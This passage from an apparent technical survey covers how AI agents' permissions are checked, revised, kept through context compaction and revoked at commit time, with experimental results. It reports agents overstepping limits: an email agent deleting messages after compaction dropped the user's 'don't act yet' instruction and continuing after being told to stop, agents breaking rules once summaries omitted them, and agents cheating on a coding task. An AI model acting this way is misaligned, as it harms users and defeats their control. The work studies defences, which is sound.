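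All of these unsafe writes came from one model, Phi-4-mini, which gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals and had an unsafe rate of 14.7%. In a separate run, Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same unsafe rate, 14.8%. The Qwen and Gemma models, including two larger ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters, copied the version number reliably and stayed at or below 1.1%. More capable models would probably make this mistake even less often, but there is little reason to depend on them to copy the number, because the runtime already has it.

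### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The condition guard's perfect score covers only the conditions in its contract. Zheng and colleagues also prepared five hazards that the contracts left out, and ran each one twenty times:

| Operation | What changed after the agent read the data | Condition guard | Version guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a snapshot | Somebody promoted a newer snapshot of the same dataset | Allowed | Blocked |
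| Grant a role | The approval expired | Allowed | Blocked |
| Replace a compromised credential | Somebody else began replacing it | Allowed | Blocked |
| Delete an unused file | A job started to use the file | Allowed | Allowed |
| Give a job more workers | The shared quota ran out | Allowed | Allowed |

The condition guard let all five changes through every time. The version guard stopped the first three because they altered the record the agent had read. It missed the other two because the database stored the references and the quota in other tables. The any-change guard also missed those two because its counter didn't cover those tables.

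A condition guard blocks less harmless work than a version guard, but it protects only against the dangers its author wrote down. A version guard blocks a lot of harmless work, but it can stop a dangerous change that nobody foresaw, as long as the change touches the item it watches. The better choice depends on how well people understand the operation. Restarting a failed job has a short, familiar list of conditions, so a condition guard suits it well. For an operation that is rare and hard to undo, needless blocks matter less and an overlooked condition could do much more harm, so a version guard is probably the better default. A system can also use both guards and, if the version has changed but every written condition still holds, pause the step and show a person what changed.

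Leaving out a condition that the authors did know about had a similar effect. In the replay of the models' proposals, removing the policy condition let through unsafe writes in 8.0% of decisions, removing the condition on the item's current status did so in 6.4%, and removing the check that nobody had already performed the action did so in 4.0%. Removing the data-integrity condition made no difference, because the check for an already performed action caught the same cases. This overlap is useful because if an author forgets one condition, another may still block the unsafe write.

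### Facts stored somewhere else

Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. Zheng and colleagues tried to repair the file deletion, which is unsafe if a job starts using the file. They first added a condition that no references to the file exist. This worked when the job finished recording its reference before the deletion began. When the two overlapped, the deletion went wrong in all 100 trials because the database checked for references before the new one became visible.

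The repair that worked required both the job and the deletion to lock the file's record before doing anything else. If the job locked it first, the deletion waited, then checked the references and found the new one. There were no unsafe deletions in 100 trials, and the median deletion took 2.31 milliseconds instead of 2.10. The method requires every program that adds references to take the lock, because one that skips it can bring the fault back.

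Checking a fact is harder when it belongs to another system. In one of ShiftGuard's designs, a separate service confirmed the agent's authorisation before the database made the change. In the main test, 9.1% of this design's writes were unsafe, all because the authorisation changed after the service had confirmed it. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case with refunds in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*. Their software checked an outside refund policy, the policy changed, and the software then tried to issue the refund. A database that checked only the order's version allowed the refund in all 100 repetitions. When it also checked the policy's version in the same transaction, it refused all 100.

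The release has this problem because the freeze is in the operations team's calendar, and somebody can add a freeze just after the release service has read the calendar. The operations team could instead declare freezes through the release service, which could then process freezes and releases in a single order. If that isn't practical, the organisation has to accept a small gap between the check and the release, or have a person coordinate the release.

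### What to do after a change

Blocking isn't the only possible response to a change. Lyu and colleagues use the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund for a faulty item, at a time when it may refund up to £100. Their system, ATR, records the conditions that justify the refund and gives one of four responses when something changes:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Refresh the name and keep the refund |
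| The limit falls to £90 | Keep the refund |
| A correction shows that the item has no defect | Plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block the refund |

All five changes produce a new version of something the agent read, which Lyu and colleagues call a *version conflict*. Only the last three are *decision conflicts*, in which the reason for the refund no longer holds. ATR also records which facts each condition depends on, so it can recheck only the conditions affected by a change. With 4,093 recorded facts, a recheck took 9.3 microseconds, compared with about 2,600 for a full scan. Both times are very short, so rechecking fewer conditions matters most when each one requires a call to an outside service.

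ATR gave the intended response in all 210,000 test runs. These runs repeated only fifteen cases, and the researchers wrote both the conditions and the expected responses, so the result shows that the software follows its rules. To test an incomplete record of dependencies, they randomly left out the one critical link in 10% of cases, and ATR allowed an unsafe action in 9.97% of cases. When it is unclear which facts a condition depends on, they recommend linking the condition to everything the agent read, although this requires more rechecking.

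After a block, the agent needs to know what happened, or it may simply try again. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small models on changes that had made the action unsafe, so that no retry was acceptable:

| What the agent received | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| "The version changed", with the current record | 26.6% |
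| "A precondition failed", with the current record | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

The wording saves time and avoids repeated requests, but safety doesn't depend on it, because the guard would have stopped these retries too. Most of the improvement came from giving the agent the current record and telling it that a precondition had failed. Naming the exact condition added a small further improvement.

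### How long a reviewer's verdict stays good

Software can recheck a price in less than a millisecond, but a language model may need several seconds to judge whether an action is safe, and the situation can change again in that time. A *validity horizon* is an estimate of how long a reviewer's verdict will stay valid as the system keeps changing.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied this in systems that continually adjust themselves, such as a sensor network that changes its transmission settings when there is interference. Their method, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, follows one number that determines whether an action is acceptable. For the sensor network, it is the share of data packets that get lost, which must not exceed 0.10. The horizon is

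δ = min(δ_max, max(m, 0) / max(v, ε)).

Here m is the margin, the distance between the current value and the limit, and v is a running average of how much the value has recently changed per step. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when the value is standing still, and δ_max caps the horizon. The method updates the average at each step:

new v = 0.1 × latest change + 0.9 × old v.

Suppose packet loss is 0.06, so the margin is 0.04. If the old average change was 0.003 and the latest change was 0.013, the new average is 0.0013 + 0.0027 = 0.004. The horizon is then 0.04 / 0.004 = 10 steps, provided the cap is at least that high. If the network updates every quarter of a second and the approval takes two seconds, the verdict is eight steps old when the system uses it, but still valid because it is within the horizon. If the average change had been 0.01, the horizon would have been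 four steps, so the verdict would have expired and the system would have applied a fallback chosen in advance.

Shraga and colleagues tested the method in five simulators, with a delay of eight steps in each. The table gives the share of initially correct approvals that had become wrong by the time the system used them:

| Simulator | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT, a sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
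| SimTune, tuning a simulator for computing resources | 24.7% | 0% |
| mRUBiS, a self-repairing online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| SWITCH, choosing between image-recognition models | 6.8% | 0% |
| SimDex, assigning jobs to computers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A method can get a low figure in this table by rejecting nearly everything, so the system's performance also matters. Shraga and colleagues report performance only for the sensor network. Its average reward, a score for how well it ran, was −960 both with and without the shield. A fixed time limit on every approval reduced the reward to −1,200. This is some evidence for adapting the limit to the situation, though it comes from a single simulator.

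The reviewer in this test was a fixed program, not a language model. Its approvals were always correct at the start, which isolates the effect of delay. In a separate test on the sensor network, Shraga and colleagues found that between 11.5% and 36.8% of approvals from four language models were wrong by the time of use, though some may have been wrong from the start. Nobody has yet tested the shield with a language-model reviewer.

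The horizon is a rough estimate and can fail when a value jumps. It also needs a number with a meaningful distance to a limit, such as a budget, a price or a server's load. It would be no use for a release freeze, which is either in force or not. Even for a suitable number, reading the current value at the moment of commit is better than relying on a prediction, where possible. The horizon is most useful when the verdict rests on a longer review that software can't repeat in time.

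Shraga and colleagues propose that every approval come with a *freshness contract* that records what the reviewer checked, when the system observed the facts, when the approval expires or needs rechecking, and what happens if it has expired. The expiry period has to start at the observation, because a verdict can already be several seconds out of date when the reviewer gives it. What happens after expiry needs as much thought as the expiry time, since doing nothing can also be harmful, for example when the expired approval was for restarting a failed server.

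## Updating permissions when instructions change during a task

When a user changes their instructions while an agent is working, the system has to decide which earlier permissions still apply. For example, a user asks an agent to book Friday flights for two passengers, A and B, and allows up to $100 for each ticket. After the agent has found both flights, the user writes that B now has to travel on Saturday.

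A user might approve flights for two travellers, A and B, with a price limit for each, and then change B's travel date from Friday to another day. It is better for the system to cancel only the permission for B's Friday flight, which requires a record of which permissions depend on B's travel date. If the system cancelled every permission, the user would have to approve A's flight and both price limits again, although none of these has changed. If it kept every permission, the agent could still buy B a Friday ticket that nobody wants.

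### The Authorization Closure Graph

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, propose such a record. Their Authorization Closure Graph (ACG) stores a task's permissions outside the model as a network of nodes, of three kinds:

- An *authority node* holds something the user has allowed, such as B's travel date or the $100 limit.
- An *evidence node* holds a fact from a trusted source, such as the airline's current quote.
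- A *derived node* holds something that follows from other nodes, such as the amount the user will pay.

Each edge runs from a parent node to a node that depends on it. Every node has a version number, and a derived node also records the versions of its parents. If the airline raises a quote from $80 to $120, the quote gets a new version number, and the payment based on the old quote becomes unavailable until the software recalculates it.

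A recalculated payment of $120 is up to date, but the user hasn't agreed to pay it. ACG therefore tracks availability and authority separately. For a derived node v, avail(v) is 1 if its value is current and 0 if it isn't, and auth(v) is 1 if the user has authorised that value. Developers give each derived node one of three rules:

- Inherited: auth(v) = avail(v) × ∏ auth(u)
- Bounded: auth(v) = avail(v) × b(v) × ∏ auth(u)
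- Separately confirmed: auth(v) = avail(v) × q(v)

The product ∏ runs over the parents u that pass authority to v, so a single unauthorised parent makes it 0. It excludes evidence nodes, because knowing a price doesn't give anyone permission to pay it. b(v) is 1 if the value is within the user's stated limit, and q(v) is 1 if the user has approved this exact value at its current version.

A step can inherit an earlier permission if its result adds no new consequence, and a bounded rule can cover a payment with a price limit. Consequences the user may not have expected need separate confirmation. For example, if a user pays a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate, the remaining $152 is lost. The user has to approve that loss as well as the booking.

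Six operations can change the graph:

| Operation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Adds authority | The user sets a $100 limit |
| Revise | Replaces part of the authority | B's date changes to Saturday |
| Revoke | Withdraws authority | The user no longer wants a ticket for B |
| Observe | Records evidence from a trusted source | The airline quotes $120 |
| Confirm | Approves a displayed action and its consequences | The user accepts losing $152 |
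| Group | Sets the scope of authority for several related actions | Both passengers take the same flight but have their own seats |

Observe needs a verified source, and the other five need an authenticated response from the user. The agent can propose a booking, but it can't add authority to the graph. In a group, the software distinguishes shared details from individual ones. If the travel date is a shared detail, any change to it applies to both passengers.

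### Moving one passenger to Saturday

In the booking example, the date belongs to each passenger separately. The change then goes through the graph like this:

1. The user moves B to Saturday, and a Revise operation gives B's date a new value and version.
2. The software invalidates everything that depends on B's date, including the Friday flight and its price. A's date, flight and limit don't depend on it, so they stay as they are.
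3. The agent proposes a Saturday flight for B. The software has no current quote for that flight, so it asks the airline, and an Observe operation records $120.
4. The software recalculates the payment. Its value is current and the user's limit is valid, but $120 exceeds $100, so auth(v) = 1 × 0 × 1 = 0.
5. The user sees the proposed booking, the price, the $20 excess, and a statement that the new limit would apply only to B.
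6. If the user agrees, a Revise operation raises B's limit to $120. The payment becomes authorised, and the software checks the same booking again before the agent buys the ticket.

Step 2 is *selective invalidation*. If Δ is the set of nodes that an operation changes directly, the software updates

I = Δ ∪ descendants(Δ)

and leaves every other node alone. Just before the purchase, it also checks that nothing it relied on has a new version, much like the version guard for outside data.

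The user had the authority to set the new limit, but users can't waive the business's rules. If the airline doesn't allow a cancellation, the software blocks it without asking the user to approve it.

Tying approvals to versions can also mean asking the user an extra question. Suppose a quote rises from $80 to $120 and then returns to $80. A payment authorised up to a limit is automatically authorised again once the price is back within that limit. But a consequence the user confirmed separately is not, because they approved it under an older version of the quote. The user may therefore have to approve an amount they have already accepted.

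### Asking only for what is missing

When an action lacks evidence or authority, the software works out the smallest set of requests that covers everything missing. Wang and colleagues call this *minimal repair*. Let M be the set of missing requirements, and write m′ ≺ m if m follows from m′ purely by inheritance. The software requests

F = {m ∈ M : there is no m′ ∈ M with m′ ≺ m}.

Suppose a quote p is missing, along with two results d₁ and d₂ that follow from it by inheritance, and an unrelated approval q. Then M = {p, d₁, d₂, q} and F = {p, q}. F omits d₁ and d₂ because the software can calculate them once the quote arrives. A result with a bounded or separately confirmed rule stays in F, because a new fact can't replace the user's consent.

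Wang and colleagues prove that F is the unique smallest set with this coverage. If no other missing item leads to a requirement, the only way to cover that requirement is to request it. The graph has no loops, so every other missing item traces back to one of these requirements.

The proof covers one check of one action and doesn't show that the conversation will be as short as possible. In the booking example, the software needed two rounds because it had to get the quote before it could discover that the price limit was a problem. The user may refuse a request, and new evidence may reveal a rule that blocks the action altogether. There might also have been a Saturday flight for $95 that needed no new permission, but minimal repair wouldn't find it because the action is fixed. An agent that first looks for a plan within its existing grant, as Zhou and Zhang suggest, is more likely to find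 such an option.

### Results on airline and retail tasks

Wang and colleagues tested ACG on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer requests using a company's tools and policy. They ran all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.6-Flash, while another model simulated the customer. They compared ACG with an agent that had the policy only in its prompt, and with AgentSpec, Progent and ToolGuard, which turns company policy into code that checks each tool.

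A change to a booking, order or account counted as unsafe if it broke company policy or lacked adequate authorisation. Two language-model reviewers judged every change without knowing which method had produced it, and a person settled their disagreements. Adding up the three models and both domains gives 492 runs per method:

| Method | Runs completed | Runs with an unsafe change | Runs completed with no unsafe change |
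|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 366 | 75 | 336 |
| AgentSpec | 361 | 41 | 353 |
| ToolGuard | 312 | 43 | 294 |
| Progent | 291 | 45 | 270 |
| ACG | 379 | 8 | 378 |

ACG didn't reduce unsafe runs by refusing more work. The improvement was largest on the airline tasks. With Gemini, for example, the share of safe changes rose from 58.4% to 94.7%, while the number of completed tasks stayed the same. ACG did slightly worse on retail tasks with DeepSeek, safely completing 85.1% of them, compared with 86.8% for the prompt-only agent.

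These results are weaker evidence for selective invalidation than for ACG as a whole, because many of the tasks don't depend on a user revising an earlier permission. In one task where no permission changed, the agent with only the prompt cancelled an airline booking that didn't qualify for cancellation, while the agent with ACG followed the policy and left the booking alone.

The researchers therefore removed parts of ACG and repeated the airline tasks, with 150 runs per version. A version that discarded every permission after a change and requested everything missing had 18 unsafe runs. Adding minimal repair alone gave 21, and adding selective invalidation alone gave 16. Full ACG, which uses both, had 6 unsafe runs and 108 safe completions, compared with 97 or 98 safe completions for the reduced versions. Most of the increase in safe completions came from DeepSeek. For each of the other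 two models, one of the reduced versions safely completed as many tasks as full ACG. Each task ran only once per model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Removing either of two other parts had a similar effect on safety. There were 18 unsafe runs without separate approval of consequences such as the lost $152, and also 18 when the software stored separate grants instead of a shared group.

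A second test, ClosureBench, directly addresses changing permissions. It takes 13 proposed changes from recorded DeepSeek conversations, builds different sets of dependencies around them, and alters permissions or evidence before the action runs. In each of the 936 cases, a method can request a limited number of missing items.

| Method | Unsafe cases | Correct and safe with 4 requests | Correct and safe with 16 requests |
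|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every approval | 702 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Discard every approval after a change | 0 | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Discard affected approvals, request everything missing | 0 | 69.4% | 91.7% |
| ACG | 0 | 91.7% | 100% |

The figures for unsafe cases apply to a limit of four requests. Discarding every approval was safe, but it used up the requests on permissions that hadn't changed. The researchers wrote the dependencies and the users' answers, so the percentages don't predict how often real users would run into either problem. The table still gives a fair picture of the trade-off between stale permissions and needless questions.

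### Dependence on the developers' specification

ACG can trace a change only along the edges its developers have defined. For every tool, the developers have to write down which facts matter, which business rules apply, what consequences follow, and which of the three authority rules applies to each consequence.

To let the software cancel a retail order, for example, developers have to specify that the order must belong to the customer and still be pending, and that the reason must be one the shop accepts. They also have to specify where the software gets the payment history, how it calculates the refund, that the customer must confirm the refund, and that one approval covers one cancellation. If they forget the refund, the software won't ask the customer to confirm it. If they leave out the edge between a flight and its travel date, changing the date won't cancel the permission for the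 flight. The proofs assume the specification is right, so they don't protect against either mistake.

Like Zhu and Wang's protocol for new subgoals, ACG therefore suits an airline or a shop better than an agent with an open terminal.

### When a summary replaces the user's instructions

ACG keeps permissions outside the conversation. Many agents rely on the conversation for permissions, so they can lose a restriction that the user never changed. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long task nearly fills the context window, the harness usually has a model summarise the history and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*.

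In a widely reported case in February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. The instruction had worked in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process. It began deleting emails and carried on when she told it to stop, so she ran to the computer hosting it.

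Fortune (2026) reported that Yue lost her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. The explanation also comes from Yue herself. In a follow-up that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. She may have missed one, but had not worked out whether she had.

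The case led Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) to run an experiment, reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar request: suggest emails to delete, but don't act yet. After about 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the software compacted the history into a summary, and a scripted user told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the user's condition.

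A summary can also make an agent appear to have permission that the user never gave. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user said to continue, the agent deleted ten. The user was agreeing to more suggestions, but because of the summary, "continue" seemed to refer to deleting emails.

### How often limits disappear

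The share of limits that a summary keeps depends heavily on the model and the task. Wang and colleagues inserted limits into three kinds of long session and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them. Most of the summarising models were fairly small. The share kept by GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% in one setting to 98% in another.

The average loss is less alarming in real coding sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 sessions and found that 81% survived the next summary. But summaries dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of those about which features to build. An agent can often recover a missing feature request from the files it has already written, but a ban on touching a file may be recorded only in the conversation.

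The losses also accumulate, because each summary is based on the previous one. Salle and colleagues gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and nearly two after the tenth, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, so better models may reduce the problem. The missing rules can't explain why the agents began to cheat in this test, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

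Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule when a user asks for something it forbids, before and after compaction replaces the agent's context with a summary. In one example, company policy bans email to outside recipients, and the user asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in their context, but after compaction they broke one in 30% of runs. The rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't. The summaries in this test were deliberately short, which probably made the losses worse.

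Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software left intact. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user's message and by 45 when it came from a memory entry.

A missing rule doesn't always lead to harm. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found no unsafe proposals in 90 trials designed to test whether such losses change an agent's behaviour. Chen designed every final request to break the rule. The 30% therefore indicates how little prevents a forbidden action when it would help with the task, and can't be used as an estimate for ordinary work.

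### Keeping approvals outside the context

One remedy is to store the user's limits separately and add them back after every summary. In Chen's tests, this eliminated violations in all 189 runs without an attacker and added about 47 tokens each time. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so the restored limits didn't make them refuse everything.

A person or program first has to identify the limits. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and copy any limits into a separate list. It captured between 90.3% and 95.1% of them, far more than the summaries did. Approvals that users give through a gate don't need this step, because the software already has their exact terms and can save them immediately.

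The stored record should include where the permission came from. A summary may contain the words "release approved" without showing whether they came from the release manager or from a comment in the repository. Zhou and Zhang consider preserving this distinction through summaries an open problem, and suggest linking each statement to its evidence and to the role of its source.

The record also needs to include the permission's scope. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes between rules that disappear, rules that become weaker and rules that end up attached to the wrong thing. If a summary keeps the new $120 limit but omits that it applies only to B, the agent may also spend $120 on A's ticket.

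The stored rules take up space in the context window too. Santos-Grueiro recommends reserving room for them and checking before each decision that every applicable rule fits. If they don't all fit, the agent should stop, because shortening them could change what they allow.

Repeating a rule to the model doesn't guarantee that it will follow the rule. In the inbox experiment, repeating the user's condition after compaction reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. A gate that checks the stored permissions before every deletion would have blocked the unauthorised deletions in those 13 sessions too, whatever was in the agent's context. The gate has to use the current version of those permissions, or it would still refuse B's $120 ticket after the user had raised the limit.

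## Withdrawing authority between steps

A changed instruction often leaves the agent with work it may still do, but sometimes a person wants to withdraw permission for a step altogether. Suppose that at 15:05 the release manager learns that revision 4be91c7 calculates tax wrongly, and withdraws the approval given at 14:00. Whether this stops the release depends on how far the request has got and whether the release service rechecks the approval before publishing.

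### Permission that continues during use

In classic access control, software checks a user's rights only before access begins. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, argued that this doesn't suit long-lived access or immediate revocation. They proposed *usage control*, in which software can decide whether to permit a use before it starts, while it continues, or both. The decision can depend on attributes of the user and the object, on obligations, and on conditions in the surrounding system. Use can also change attributes that affect the next decision. For example, buying an e-book reduces the buyer's balance.

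If an agent spends an hour reading a customer database, usage control allows the database to cut it off halfway. Publishing a program has no halfway point, so the last useful decision comes just before the commit. Park and Sandhu leave delegation to later work and don't specify where in a system the checks should run. Both omissions matter for agents, which pass work to each other and act through services run by different organisations.

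### What revocation can still stop

Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed. For the release, the possibilities are:

| Progress of the release | What withdrawing the approval can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not sent a request | Make the release service refuse the request when it comes | Remove information the agent has already read |
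| The request is waiting in a queue | Stop it, if the service checks the approval again before publishing | Stop it if the service relies on the check it made when the request arrived |
| The service has started to publish | Stop it, if the service can still cancel or refuse the change | Cancel it merely by disabling the agent's credential |
| The new version is running | Prevent another use of the approval | Undo the release, which needs a rollback with its own authority |
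| The request has timed out | Block a retry | Show whether the original request succeeded |

The second row describes a fault that has occurred in released software. Jenkins, a widely used program for building and testing code, can require an administrator to approve a script before it runs. A November 2024 security advisory describes a version of a Jenkins plug-in that would rebuild an earlier job even after someone revoked the script's approval. Santos-Grueiro ran the vendor's test on two versions of the plug-in and found that the faulty one allowed the rebuild and the repaired one blocked it.

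Cancelling a task also doesn't guarantee that its effects will stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that both MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, treat cancellation as a request to cooperate. A successful reply shows only that the other side accepted the request or tried to act on it. By then, the task may have queued a job, given a credential to another agent, or begun a change that no longer needs the original credential.

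### One complete justification at commit

Santos-Grueiro's proposal, *commit-time authorisation* (CTA), requires a service to find at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect at the moment of commit. A justification has five parts:

| Part | What must hold | In the release |
|---|---|---|
| Grant g | Somebody with authority has permitted this effect, and the permission is still live | The release manager's approval of 4be91c7 |
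| Premises P | The facts behind the permission are still true | Production is running version 2.4.1 |
| Dependencies O | Earlier work that the effect relies on has finished | The test service has completed its run |
| Binding b | The request matches the permitted effect | The request names 4be91c7 and production |
| Eligibility e | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the path through which the request came | The developer has not cancelled this run of the agent |

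Let c be the exact effect and x be the combination of c and the current state of the relevant systems. For a justification J = (g, P, O, b, e), the test is

Valid(x, J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e).

The symbol ∧ means "and". *Shape* requires every item listed in the policy to appear exactly once, *Trusted* requires each item to come from a party entitled to supply it, and *Coherent* requires all items to belong to the same justification. The last five conditions correspond to the rows of the table. A policy can omit premises, dependencies or eligibility if the effect doesn't need them, but it always needs a grant and a binding.

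If 𝒞 is the set of justifications that come with a request, the service may apply the effect when

CTA(x, 𝒞) = ∃J ∈ 𝒞 : Valid(x, J).

At least one justification in the set must pass every test. If two release managers have each approved the release and one withdraws, the other's approval can still support the release. An organisation that requires both approvals has to write that into the policy.

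CommitGate, the software that implements the idea, collects signed statements from the services responsible for each fact. If the statements provide a complete justification, it passes the request to the service that will make the change. That service checks again in the same indivisible operation as the write, because the release manager could withdraw the approval just after CommitGate's check.

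In 96 scripted runs on three small services, Santos-Grueiro tested four designs, each on twelve authorised and twelve unauthorised cases. A design that rechecked only the resource before writing let through nine of the twelve unauthorised effects. A full check inside the write stopped all twelve and allowed all twelve authorised effects, with or without CommitGate before it, so the safety came from that check. CommitGate makes a smaller contribution by reporting which evidence is missing and letting different services share the code that selects a justification.

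A service can also block harmless requests if it records revocation too broadly. In a further test, services used a single counter for all approvals or resources, so any change invalidated every pending request. They blocked all nine harmless cases, including some where the only change was a replaced approval for a different effect. All nine went ahead when each justification referred only to facts relevant to its own effect.

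### A live approval and a current version that don't belong together

The coherence condition prevents a mistake that is easy to make when different services answer different parts of the question. Suppose an agent wants to close ticket 42, and the following happens:

1. Approval 3 permits the agent to close the ticket at version 7.
2. A customer adds a message saying that the fault has returned, which moves the ticket to version 8.
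3. Approval 4 permits the agent to close it at version 8.
4. The second approver reads the message and withdraws approval 4. Nobody withdraws approval 3.

No live approval covers closing the ticket in its current state. But software that checks each item separately can take the grant from approval 3 and the version from approval 4:

| Check | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the grant live? | Yes | No | Yes, from approval 3 |
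| Does the approved version match version 8? | No | Yes | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Does the request match the approved change? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do all the items belong to one justification? | Yes | Yes | No |

Without the last row, the mixture passes. Nobody has forged anything, and every statement in it is both genuine and current. The fault lies in the order of the logic. The careless check asks whether each item has some justification that satisfies it, while the correct one asks whether some justification satisfies every item:

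careless: ∀ item ∃J : J passes on that item

correct: ∃J ∀ item : J passes on that item

CTA prevents the mixture by giving each justification a unique identifier and requiring every signed statement to include it. If the approval service supports it, a simpler solution is to write the ticket's version into the approval. A check of approval 3 would then find version 7 and fail.

Santos-Grueiro confirmed the fault by removing the coherence check from a LangChain adapter, which then applied a mixed request it had previously refused. He constructed this case, and none of the seventeen advisories he reviewed describes such a mixture. The danger is therefore worth designing against, but there is no evidence yet of how often it occurs in practice.

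### When approval and resource belong to different services

The release service can check an approval and publish in one operation if it stores both the approval and the record of what is running. But often a separate service stores the approvals, and neither service can lock the other's records, so a gap remains between checking the approval and publishing.

CTA handles this with a *reservation*, a short-lived permission that the approval service issues for one effect. It records the original grant, the exact effect, the versions of the resource and policy, an expiry and a unique random number. The release service checks the reservation and marks it as used in the same operation that publishes the program, so a copy with the same number won't work.

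Santos-Grueiro compared this with simpler designs in 300 runs, using separate approval and ticket services:

| Case | Check the ticket's version only | Ask both services, then write | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| Somebody withdraws the approval before the check | Applied without authority | Refused | Refused |
| Somebody withdraws the approval after the check | Applied without authority | Applied without authority | Refused |
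| Another approval still covers the change | Applied | Applied | Applied |

In the third case, the withdrawal came after CommitGate's check but before the approval service issued the reservation, so the service did not issue it. If the withdrawal comes after the reservation is issued, the agent can still use the reservation until it expires. Reservations therefore let the organisation limit the length of a gap that would otherwise be unpredictable.

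That maximum is

τ + 2ε.

τ is the reservation's lifetime, and ε is the most by which either service's clock may differ from the true time. The 2 is there because the clocks can be wrong in opposite directions.

Suppose τ is 10 seconds and ε is half a second. The approval service issues a reservation at 15:10:00, but its clock is half a second fast and shows 15:10:00.5, so it sets the expiry to 15:10:10.5. The release service's clock is half a second slow and doesn't show 15:10:10.5 until 15:10:11. The reservation therefore lasts 11 seconds, which is τ + 2ε. If the release manager withdraws the approval at 15:10:01, the agent could still publish up to ten seconds later. If the approval service's clock were slow and the release service's clock fast by the same amounts, the reservation would last nine seconds.

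A scripted test confirmed this behaviour on a simulated clock. The approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 with an expiry at tick 12, and the approval was revoked at tick 11. The resource service still accepted the reservation up to tick 12 and refused it at tick 13. Santos-Grueiro did not test revocation during a reservation's lifetime on services running in real time.

The lifetime also applies to facts that only the approval service checks. If the developer cancels the agent's run once the reservation exists, the cancellation doesn't stop the release either. For immediate revocation, the services need either a way to cancel reservations or a joint commit. CONTINUITY, a system by other researchers, does recheck whether somebody has withdrawn the source approval. But when Santos-Grueiro ran its code, the code applied a permit for version 7 of a ticket to version 8, a change that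 CTA refuses.

### Choosing the lifetime

An authorisation with a very short lifetime leaves little time for an unauthorised release, but it can also expire before the agent uses it. In one test, sixteen workers simultaneously requested changes to different resources. When all sixteen shared one client program, almost no requests finished within 100 milliseconds, because the client caused a median delay of 342 milliseconds. When each worker had its own program, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds and more than 99% within 300.

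When the sixteen workers all tried to change the same resource, only one succeeded, even with a ten-second lifetime. The first write changed the version, which invalidated the other fifteen reservations. Those workers need to read the new version and obtain new authority. A longer lifetime doesn't help, and it gives a revoked approval more time to take effect.

These tests suggest that a lifetime of about a second is practical for services close together in one data centre. The estimated difference between the two computers' clocks was below 0.85 milliseconds, so nearly all of the bound came from τ. Services on different continents, or with poorly synchronised clocks, would need their own measurements.

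### Measured overhead

The full path through both services, from CommitGate's check to the completed change, typically took a median of 47 to 57 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro compared CommitGate with a simpler program that applied the same policy and used the same reservations. CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and less than a millisecond on average to the whole path. Putting the services on separate cloud computers added 2.4 to 3.0 milliseconds.

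The comparison measures the time added by CommitGate's signed statements, not by reservations in general. Most of the time went on issuing and using the reservation, which took roughly 26 and 29 milliseconds respectively in one desktop run of the simpler program, compared with about 5 for the initial check. A service that can check the approval within its own write avoids the extra exchange.

### What the proofs assume

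Santos-Grueiro also wrote a mathematical model of CTA and checked its proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They establish that every effect in the model's log had a complete, valid justification when the service applied it, and that nobody can use a reservation twice or for a different effect. The guarantees depend on these assumptions:

- Every protected effect passes through the checking service.
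- The service checks the authority and makes the change as one indivisible operation.
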